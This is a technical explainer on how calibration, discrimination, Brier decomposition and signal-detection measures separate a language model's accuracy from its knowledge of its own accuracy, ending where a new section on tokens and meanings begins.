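# Why training that improves accuracy may not improve a model's knowledge of its own accuracy

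## Being right and knowing when one is right

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from existing text. Its accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Telling which of its answers are correct is a separate ability. Psychologists study this ability in people as part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and researchers now use the term for language models too. The model, or someone measuring it, gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, called the model's confidence. Here, a model "knows" when it is right if its confidence rises and falls with the answer's chance of being correct.

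Two models can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how well they know when they are right. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. The first, Flat, gives every answer 60% confidence. The second, Split, gives each of its six correct answers 90% and each of its four errors 15%. Both models have 60% accuracy and 60% average confidence.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Flat is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 60% of its answers at 60% confidence are correct, but a reader can't use its confidence to find the four errors. Split's calibration is slightly off, since its answers at 90% were all correct and its answers at 15% were all wrong, but a reader who believes the high-confidence answers and ignores the low-confidence ones will make no mistakes. Unlike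 Flat, Split has discrimination, also called metacognitive sensitivity, which is the ability of confidence to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a model like Flat to make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They note that cognitive scientists call the analogous property resolution, and that some consider it a better guide to metacognitive accuracy than calibration.

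The difference matters to anyone who cannot check every answer. Suppose an overseer has time to check four of the ten. With Split, the overseer checks the four answers at 15% and catches every error. With Flat, the overseer can only choose at random, and four checks will catch 1.6 errors on average. The difference also matters for abstention, which means declining to answer. If Split abstains below 50% confidence, it gives six right answers and no wrong ones. Under any such threshold, Flat answers either everything or nothing. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, give a medical example: when the evidence conflicts or information about the patient is missing, a system that reports this sends the case to a clinician, whereas a confident answer would not. Yona and colleagues argue that as models improve, users find the outputs harder to verify and so depend more on the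 confidence that comes with them.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

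$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The best possible ECE is 0. All of Flat's answers fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Split has six answers in a bin with a gap of 0.1 and four in a bin with a gap of 0.15, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. On ECE alone, Flat is the better model. A constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always brings ECE to zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

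ECE also depends on the choice of bins and the sample size. If all ten of Split's answers go into a single bin, its ECE drops to 0 too, because its average confidence equals its accuracy. Ten questions are also too few to show that Split is miscalibrated. If 90% and 15% were exactly the right probabilities, Split would still get six out of six and none out of four about 28% of the time. The example therefore assumes that the same pattern holds over thousands of questions.

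For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is less helpful than the meaning. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer, picked at random, has higher confidence than an incorrect answer picked at random, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\Bigr)$$

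Here $i$ indexes the $n_+$ correct answers, $j$ indexes the $n_-$ incorrect ones, and $c$ is confidence. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. Split gives the correct answer higher confidence in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. Flat gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Kumaran (2026) observes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. This makes Split's fault much easier to fix than Flat's. Someone who notices that Split's 90% answers are always right and its 15% answers always wrong can relabel them 100% and 0%, which makes Split perfectly calibrated. Relabelling can't fix Flat because it gave all ten answers the same 60% score, and they would still share one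 score after any relabelling.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $z_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Flat is off by 0.4 six times and by 0.6 four times, for a score of 0.24. Split is off by 0.1 six times and by 0.15 four times, for a score of 0.015. Split therefore scores much better than Flat, which reverses their ranking by ECE.

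The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a way of scoring confidence under which reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. To see why, let an answer have probability $p$ of being correct and let the reported confidence be $q$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$, so an honest report minimizes the average penalty. With $p$ at 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.40 for a report of 100%. A rule can easily lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and the outcome, without the square, it would average 0.48 for a report of 60% and only 0.40 for a report of 100%, so exaggerating would reduce the penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists other proper rules, including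 the logarithmic score, which sets the penalty at $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for an incorrect one.

The same equation, applied to each group of answers with equal confidence, shows where each model loses points. Flat's 0.24 comes entirely from the $p(1-p)$ term, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Split's 0.015 comes entirely from the $(q-p)^2$ term, which measures miscalibration.

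| | Flat | Split | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0 |

Real models lie between these extremes. Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. The example holds accuracy fixed because a change in accuracy can by itself change these measures.

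### Stated and internal confidence

The example doesn't specify where the numbers come from, but with a real model the source makes a large difference. Stated confidence is confidence that the model writes out, either as a number or as a hedge such as "probably". In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) obtain it by prompting the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct.

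Researchers compute a model's internal confidence from its token probabilities or from the agreement among its sampled answers. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D, rescale them to sum to 1, and use the largest as the confidence. For answers of several tokens, Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low just because it is long. Terranova and colleagues also ask the model the same question ten times and use the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven samples agree, the confidence is 0.7.

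Nothing in how a language model works forces its stated confidence to match its internal confidence. A stated "90%" is text, generated from the model's probabilities for what to write after a request for confidence. Those probabilities depend on how such numbers appeared in its training text and on what later training encouraged. Internal confidence is the probability of the answer itself, which is read at a different place in the output. Some oddities of stated confidence look like writing habits. Across 23 models, Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages favoured multiples of five and sometimes fell below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

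In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with the probabilities the models gave to the options they chose. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. It was higher, at 0.48, for averages over whole tasks and models, but an average doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to compression. If a model rates nearly everything 8 or 10, or its token probabilities are nearly all close to 1, one measure has little variation for the other to match.

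Compression may be only part of the explanation. Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, then choose whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. Across four models and two sets of questions, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence on a labelled scale. Stated confidence predicted the later choice considerably better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence largely reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer, which only partly overlaps with the answer's chance of being right.

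Stated confidence and confidence measured from token probabilities each seem to capture part of a richer internal signal, so stated confidence is not just a bad copy of the other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, just before it answered. That activity helped predict stated confidence even after accounting for token probabilities, and helped predict token-based confidence even after accounting for stated confidence.

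Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and changed only that text. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.757 when they followed the prompt that had produced them. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so which method did better depended on the text before the answer.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret as confidence when a model reasons at length before answering. Such a model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer get a high probability even when the reasoning is weak. Damani and colleagues found this inflation in a model they had trained by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Ranking the model's answers by token probability still helped separate correct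 answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.72, where 0.50 is chance), but ranking them by its stated confidence did not (0.50). For a model trained and tested on mathematics, neither measure was much use (0.52 for token probability and 0.47 for stated confidence).

Measuring confidence by agreement among samples also misses consistent errors, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples scores a perfect 1. A claim that some kind of training "damages calibration" is therefore incomplete without a specified measure of confidence.

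### What each stage of training receives

Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models released with the data and intermediate versions from every stage, follows a typical order, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. The first stage is text prediction, also called pretraining, which took about 47 of the 56 days for the larger version. The model receives trillions of tokens of text, and the training signal at each position is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, and all later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning on examples, the model still predicts tokens, but now in good responses to prompts, about 2.3 million of them for the version that reasons before it answers. Preference training follows. In its standard form, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, people compare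 responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from the compared pairs without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When the fixed reward is 1, this is the correctness-only reward.

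On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the larger reasoning model's accuracy rose from 66.2% after fine-tuning to 70.7% after preference training and 78.1% after the longest run of reinforcement learning. Accuracy scores like these would be the same for Flat and Split.

One way to test whether a training stage's signal depends on the model's confidence or only on its answer is to replace Flat with Split, keep the ten answers the same, and see whether the signal changes. Under the correctness-only reward it does not, since each model scores 6. Neither model would gain by abstaining on a doubtful question, because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as an error, while a guess might earn 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation in general reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The earlier stages are harder to classify.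 Text prediction scores a probability by the logarithmic rule, but it is the probability of the next token, not the probability that an answer is true. Preference training scores whole responses, and the judge may like or dislike a stated "60%" or a "probably" just as it may any other part of the response.

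## How to measure knowledge of accuracy apart from accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 95% confidence in every answer. It gets 40 right. After more training it gets 63 right, and it still states 95% every time. Like Flat, it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so it is no better at telling them apart. Two of the three usual measures improve anyway:

| | Before | After |
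|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 63% |
| ECE | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Brier score | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ECE here is the distance between 95% and the accuracy, so each additional correct answer lowers it by 0.01. The Brier penalty is 0.0025 for a correct answer and 0.9025 for an error, so the score falls whenever an error becomes a correct answer. Someone who saw only these two scores might conclude that the training had taught the model something about its own reliability. The numbers are invented, but Damani and colleagues saw much the same pattern in the model they trained on HotpotQA.

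### Splitting the Brier score

Splitting the Brier score's $p(1-p)$ term, the source of Flat's whole penalty, shows where an improvement came from. The method goes back to a 1973 paper by Murphy, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. In the notation used for ECE, with $\bar a$ for overall accuracy, the key step is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b) = \bar a(1-\bar a) - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b-\bar a)^2 .$$

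Adding back the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy gives

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination, and is large when accuracy differs a lot between the high-confidence and low-confidence groups. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. The table applies the formula to the example, and to Flat and Split.

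| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (40 correct) | 0.3025 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.5425 |
| After training (63 correct) | 0.1024 | 0 | 0.2331 | 0.3355 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| Split | 0.0150 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 | 0.0150 |

Training improved the Brier score by 0.207, of which 0.200 came from reliability and 0.007 from uncertainty. Resolution was zero before and after training. The gain in reliability means that a reader who takes "95%" at face value is less badly misled than before, but it came from accuracy moving closer to a stated confidence that never changed.

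*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also shows that resolution equals the variance that confidence would have if each stated value matched the actual frequency of correct answers at that value. Correcting a model's calibration therefore doesn't change its resolution, provided that the correction doesn't give different stated values the same corrected value.

Resolution also depends on accuracy, because it can never exceed uncertainty. A model that separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly has a resolution of 0.24 at 60% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%. A fall in resolution after training may therefore mean only that the model makes fewer errors. Dividing resolution by uncertainty removes this ceiling effect. For the same reason, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) treats the uncertainty term as comparable only within one model and dataset. It also notes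 that the formula is exact only if confidence hardly varies within a bin. With ten bins, the score computed from the three terms differed from the actual Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. This error is small compared with the changes in the example, but not compared with many reported improvements.

Researchers can report calibration error and resolution separately, alongside AUROC. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 language models on 38 tasks.

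### Why AUROC can change when confidence does not

A change in accuracy can change AUROC except in special cases, such as when a model's confidence is constant. AUROC stayed at 0.5 in the example because it was such a case, so that result doesn't show that AUROC is the measure to use.

One problem is that mixing easy and hard questions can raise AUROC. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes an extreme case from vision research. Half of the trials contain nothing to detect, so people guess and get 50% right. The other half are so clear that people get 100% right. Anyone can give low confidence to the first half and high confidence to the second, and this alone yields an AUROC of 0.83. If every trial were equally difficult and accuracy were still 75%, this strategy would yield 0.5.

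The effect also appears, more weakly, in real data. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. AUROC was 0.034 higher over the full range of contrasts than at each person's most common contrast, although task performance did not differ significantly.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent example for language models. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times, and all ten answers have a confidence score of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten answers have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. The score identifies the harder question but doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

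They then measured the two abilities in five reasoning models on questions from mathematics competitions and graduate-level science, using four kinds of confidence score computed from token probabilities. For every model and every kind of score, the scores were better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right than at ranking right answers above wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, ranking answers to the same question was close to chance.

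A model's ability to recognise hard questions is still useful, because it can help users decide which answers to check. But it is weaker evidence that the model monitors its own work, since another model or a person might recognise the same questions as hard without seeing the answers.

Training adds a further problem by changing which errors remain. Take the 100 questions again, but let the model state 95% on 50 that look familiar and 85% on 50 that look unfamiliar. Before training it gets 25 of the familiar-looking questions right and 15 of the others. Training adds 23 correct answers, as before, and leaves every confidence score unchanged. The result depends on where the 23 fall:

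| | Before | 23 gained on familiar-looking questions | 23 gained on unfamiliar-looking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 63% | 63% |
| ECE | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

ECE is nearly the same in the two outcomes. AUROC rises to 0.85 in one and drops below chance in the other, even though the model didn't change how it assigns confidence in either case. Users have good reason to prefer the model with an AUROC of 0.85, because its confidence is now much more informative, but the training didn't teach it to judge its answers.

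*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that AUROCs cannot be compared directly between image classifiers, because each model makes its own errors and so each AUROC describes a different sorting problem. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) answers a related criticism, that AUROC rewards models for being less accurate. Across 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. This is good evidence against a general bias in one direction, but it doesn't make any particular pair of models comparable, because effects like those in the table can go either way and may cancel out over hundreds of models.

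### The correction from psychology

Psychologists met this problem earlier, because people also seem better at judging their own accuracy on easier tasks. They solved it with signal detection theory, a model of how people decide between two options from noisy evidence. They call the decision type 1 and the judgement of whether that decision was right type 2.

Suppose the task is to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each sentence produces an amount of internal evidence, a single number. The numbers for positive and negative sentences form two overlapping normal curves with the same spread, and the person answers "positive" above some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

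$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences the person calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences the person calls positive. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a $d'$ of about 2, while 69% and 31% give about 1.

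In this model, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the cut-off. When the curves are far apart, most correct answers lie far from the cut-off and most errors lie near it, so confidence separates them well. An ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision, has an AUROC of about 0.66 when $d'$ is 1 and 0.80 when $d'$ is 2. Self-monitoring is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the task.

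Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that someone gave. Dividing it by the person's actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence available to the decision, and 0.7 means that some of it was lost. In Rahnev (2025), *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, AUROC and meta-$d'$ rose by more than two standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest version of a task, while the M-ratio fell by about 0.2. Dividing by $d'$ therefore removes most of the dependence on accuracy but slightly overcorrects.

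*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, over at least 10,000 trials per task. M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models lost some of the available evidence when rating their confidence.

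AUROC largely followed $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks while the M-ratio did not, which suggests that the AUROC differences came from the tasks rather than from the models' self-monitoring. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences.

The M-ratio assumes that the evidence fits on one scale, that the two curves are normal with equal spread, and that the questions are about equally hard. Violating the last assumption by mixing contrasts raised the M-ratio by 0.178 in Rahnev and Fleming's data. The estimates are also noisy. *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports that repeated measurements of the same people agree poorly at the usual numbers of trials.

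The method's most serious limit for language models is that it requires a choice between two options, while most of their tests have four options or none. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains why substituting "correct" and "incorrect" for the two options doesn't work for open-ended questions. Both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ would then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio would be close to 1 however well or badly the model monitors itself.

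Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) also train models on this ability in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. Their measure, type-2 $d'$, keeps the formula for $d'$ but drops the ratio. They ask the model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says it knows the answer, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for questions it got wrong.

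Type-2 $d'$ corrects for a tendency to answer yes. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement between its yes-or-no replies and its results, at 90.7%. But it was right on 92.7% of the questions, so answering yes every time would have raised its agreement to 92.7%. By the rates Park and colleagues report, it answered yes for about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Its type-2 $d'$ was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

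However, type-2 $d'$ does not correct for accuracy. In the example with familiar-looking and unfamiliar-looking questions, if we count 95% confidence as yes and 85% as no, type-2 $d'$ rises from 0.53 to 2.32 when the new correct answers fall on familiar-looking questions.

Cacioli's alternative measures the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, which is the mutual information between the two divided by the entropy of correctness. It is 0 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when confidence fully determines correctness, and it doesn't require normal distributions or questions with two options. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. But it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, and in the same example it would rise from 0.03 to 0.41. Dividing by the entropy of correctness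 adjusts for the number of errors but not for which questions the model gets wrong.

### Counting overconfidence and the cost of caution

Another approach is to measure only the failure that matters most in practice. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, note that ECE may fall during reinforcement learning merely because accuracy rises. They add positive calibration error, or PCE, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

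$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{b:\ \mathrm{conf}_b > \mathrm{acc}_b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

A model that is right 80% of the time at 60% confidence has an ECE of 0.2 and a PCE of 0. PCE doesn't penalize this harmless underconfidence, but it can still fall when accuracy rises and confidence stays the same. In the example where accuracy rises from 40% to 63%, the model is overconfident in the only bin, so PCE equals ECE and falls from 0.55 to 0.32.

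PCE is more informative when it rises than when it falls, because higher accuracy tends to lower it. An increase in both therefore suggests that confidence has risen more than accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct answers, accuracy improved and PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Yona and colleagues recommend replacing both ECE and AUROC with a utility-error curve. The model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, the curve plots the share of all questions the model answers correctly (utility) against the share it answers wrongly (error rate). A method is better if it gives more correct answers at the same error rate. This comparison avoids the common mistake of crediting a method with reducing errors when it has only made the model abstain more often. The curve also shows how many correct answers a user loses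 by demanding fewer errors.

The curve measures the combined value of accuracy and discrimination. Suppose the model always states 95%, and its user will accept ten wrong answers per hundred questions. As with Flat, the user can only choose at random which questions to leave out, which leaves about 7 correct answers before training and 17 after. The curve improves, as it should, because the model is more useful.

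Dividing each axis by its largest value isolates discrimination. The curve then shows the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. This is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is AUROC. The constant-confidence model now lies on the diagonal both before and after training.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

None of these measures fully removes the effect of accuracy on open-ended questions, so the design of the comparison matters a lot. Both versions of the model should answer the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores models' forecasts on prediction markets, also takes the difference in Brier penalty on each question, so that differences in difficulty don't add noise. It uses only the questions for which both models gave a readable forecast, because failures are not random and any filled-in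 value would bias the result. Pairing the scores this way makes the comparison more precise but doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. In the 40-to-63 example, the paired difference is still 0.207.

The source of the confidence, including the prompt and the scale, also has to stay the same, since stated and internal confidence can differ so much. The grading has to stay the same too. In Cacioli's first results, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. But the automatic grader had missed correct answers inside longer sentences, rejecting 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better grading, one model gained 13 points of accuracy and fell from first to third in informativeness. The correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second set of questions. Training can easily make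 a model wordier, so the same grading fault could produce a false change between two versions of one model.

Recalibrating the model's versions from before and after training, then scoring them, removes any difference in score that simply relabelling their confidence levels could fix. Ashukha and colleagues fit one rescaling factor on half of the test questions and score the other half, then swap the halves. In the 40-to-63 example, ideal recalibration would change the stated confidence from 95% to 40% for the version before training and to 63% for the version after, and the Brier score would move only from 0.240 to 0.233. But Ashukha and colleagues found that their recalibrated logarithmic score still had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so recalibration alone is not enough to separate knowledge of accuracy from accuracy itself.

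The remaining step is to hold correctness fixed. If the model keeps its original 40 correct answers and gains 23, then 77 questions have the same result before and after training (40 right and 37 wrong). We can compute AUROC on those 77 questions with the old confidence and again with the new. Both scores are then for the same sorting problem, which meets Ashukha and colleagues' objection. In the example with familiar-looking questions, AUROC is now 0.79 both before and after training if the gains fall on those questions, and 0.47 both times if they fall on the others, so the test correctly finds no change in either case. Its weakness is that it leaves out the 23 questions whose results changed, and a model that had learned to judge its answers might show it most clearly on those.

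## What pretraining on text rewards

During pretraining, a model's penalty at each token is the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave 1%, the penalty is 4.61. The penalties for an answer's tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, so training on tokens also trains the probabilities the model gives to whole answers.

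Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score extended from two outcomes to many, and it is a proper scoring rule. If "Paris" follows some phrase in 70% of cases, the model's average penalty there is lowest when it assigns "Paris" a probability of 70%. A model with the lowest possible loss would match the true frequencies everywhere and therefore be calibrated.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often an answer follows a question in text, not how likely the answer is to be true. The two roughly agree where the text after a question usually answers it correctly, as in a list of trivia questions with answers, but they can differ where people often repeat a mistake.

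### Why a model far from the optimum can still be calibrated

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, because its size is limited and training finds only an approximate minimum. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing a proper loss over a limited family of models can even make calibration worse.

Their example uses logistic regression with one input. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Half the cases are in class 0, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are in class 1, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally common, so the true probability of class 1 is 0.5 throughout that range. The fitted curve rises through the range, so it is wrong almost everywhere in it. Logistic regression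 could have predicted 0.5 for every case, which is perfectly calibrated, but the rising curve has a lower loss.

Błasiok and colleagues replace the global optimum with a much weaker condition. Under a strictly proper loss (one that only the true probability minimizes), a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no fixed rule for relabelling its outputs, such as changing every 70% to 60%, lowers its average loss. This is because if the cases at 70% come true 70% of the time, no other number would score better on them, but if they come true 60% of the time, changing 70% to 60% lowers the loss.

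The gain can be large for a model like the one in the previous section, which states 95% and gets 40 of 100 questions right. If its 95% were a probability scored by the logarithmic rule, its average penalty would be 1.82. Relabelling 95% as 40% would cut the penalty to 0.67 without adding to the model's knowledge. Flat already meets the condition, because it states 60% and is right 60% of the time, so no relabelling can lower its penalty.

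A network cannot carry out every conceivable relabelling, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gentle ones, in which similar predictions receive similar changes. Let the gap be the most that a gentle relabelling could take off the squared loss, and let smCE be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. Then

$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

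If smoothly remapping a model's predicted probabilities cannot lower its Brier score by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar upper and lower bounds hold for cross-entropy.

Large networks plausibly meet the condition, but this is unproven. A network could perform a gentle relabelling with a few extra layers, so a badly calibrated network could easily be improved. Błasiok and colleagues expect that the training algorithm, or a developer competing for a lower loss, would already have made that improvement, though they call the claim about the training algorithm speculative. Logistic regression can stay miscalibrated because it has no such layers to add.

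Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their training loss stays close to their loss on new text. Developers of earlier image classifiers trained them on small datasets until they fitted the training examples almost perfectly. By then, a lower training loss no longer meant a lower loss on new images, and many of those classifiers were badly calibrated.

### Miscalibration as the slope of the loss

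Kalai and colleagues give a compact version of the argument for language models. Choose a threshold and let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. The model puts a total probability $\hat p(A)$ on this set, while real text falls in it with probability $p(A)$. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to 1. The loss becomes

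$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1-\hat p(A) + s\,\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s=1$, where nothing has changed yet, is

$$L'(1) = \hat p(A) - p(A).$$

The slope of the loss equals the miscalibration, $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. Suppose the model puts 80% of its probability on $A$, but real text falls in $A$ 70% of the time. The slope is 0.1, so lowering $s$ reduces the loss. The best value, $s = 0.58$, lowers the model's probability to 70% and reduces the loss by 0.028 per text. If training has brought the model to a point where adjusting $s$ no longer reduces the loss, then $\hat p(A) = p(A)$.

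This is a weak form of calibration, because it compares two totals at a single threshold, whereas ECE makes a comparison at every level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of the language, which gives every text the same probability, passes the test perfectly. (They need the quantity for a proof that calibrated base models must make some errors, which a later section takes up.)

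Researchers had seen calibrated base models before they had these explanations. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the answer options with letters and measured the probability the model gave each letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

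The question format mattered a great deal. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also tested a preference-trained model, which looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening all its probabilities by one constant largely fixed its calibration on three sets of questions. After pretraining, such a simple adjustment should have nothing left to improve.

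### From tokens to meanings

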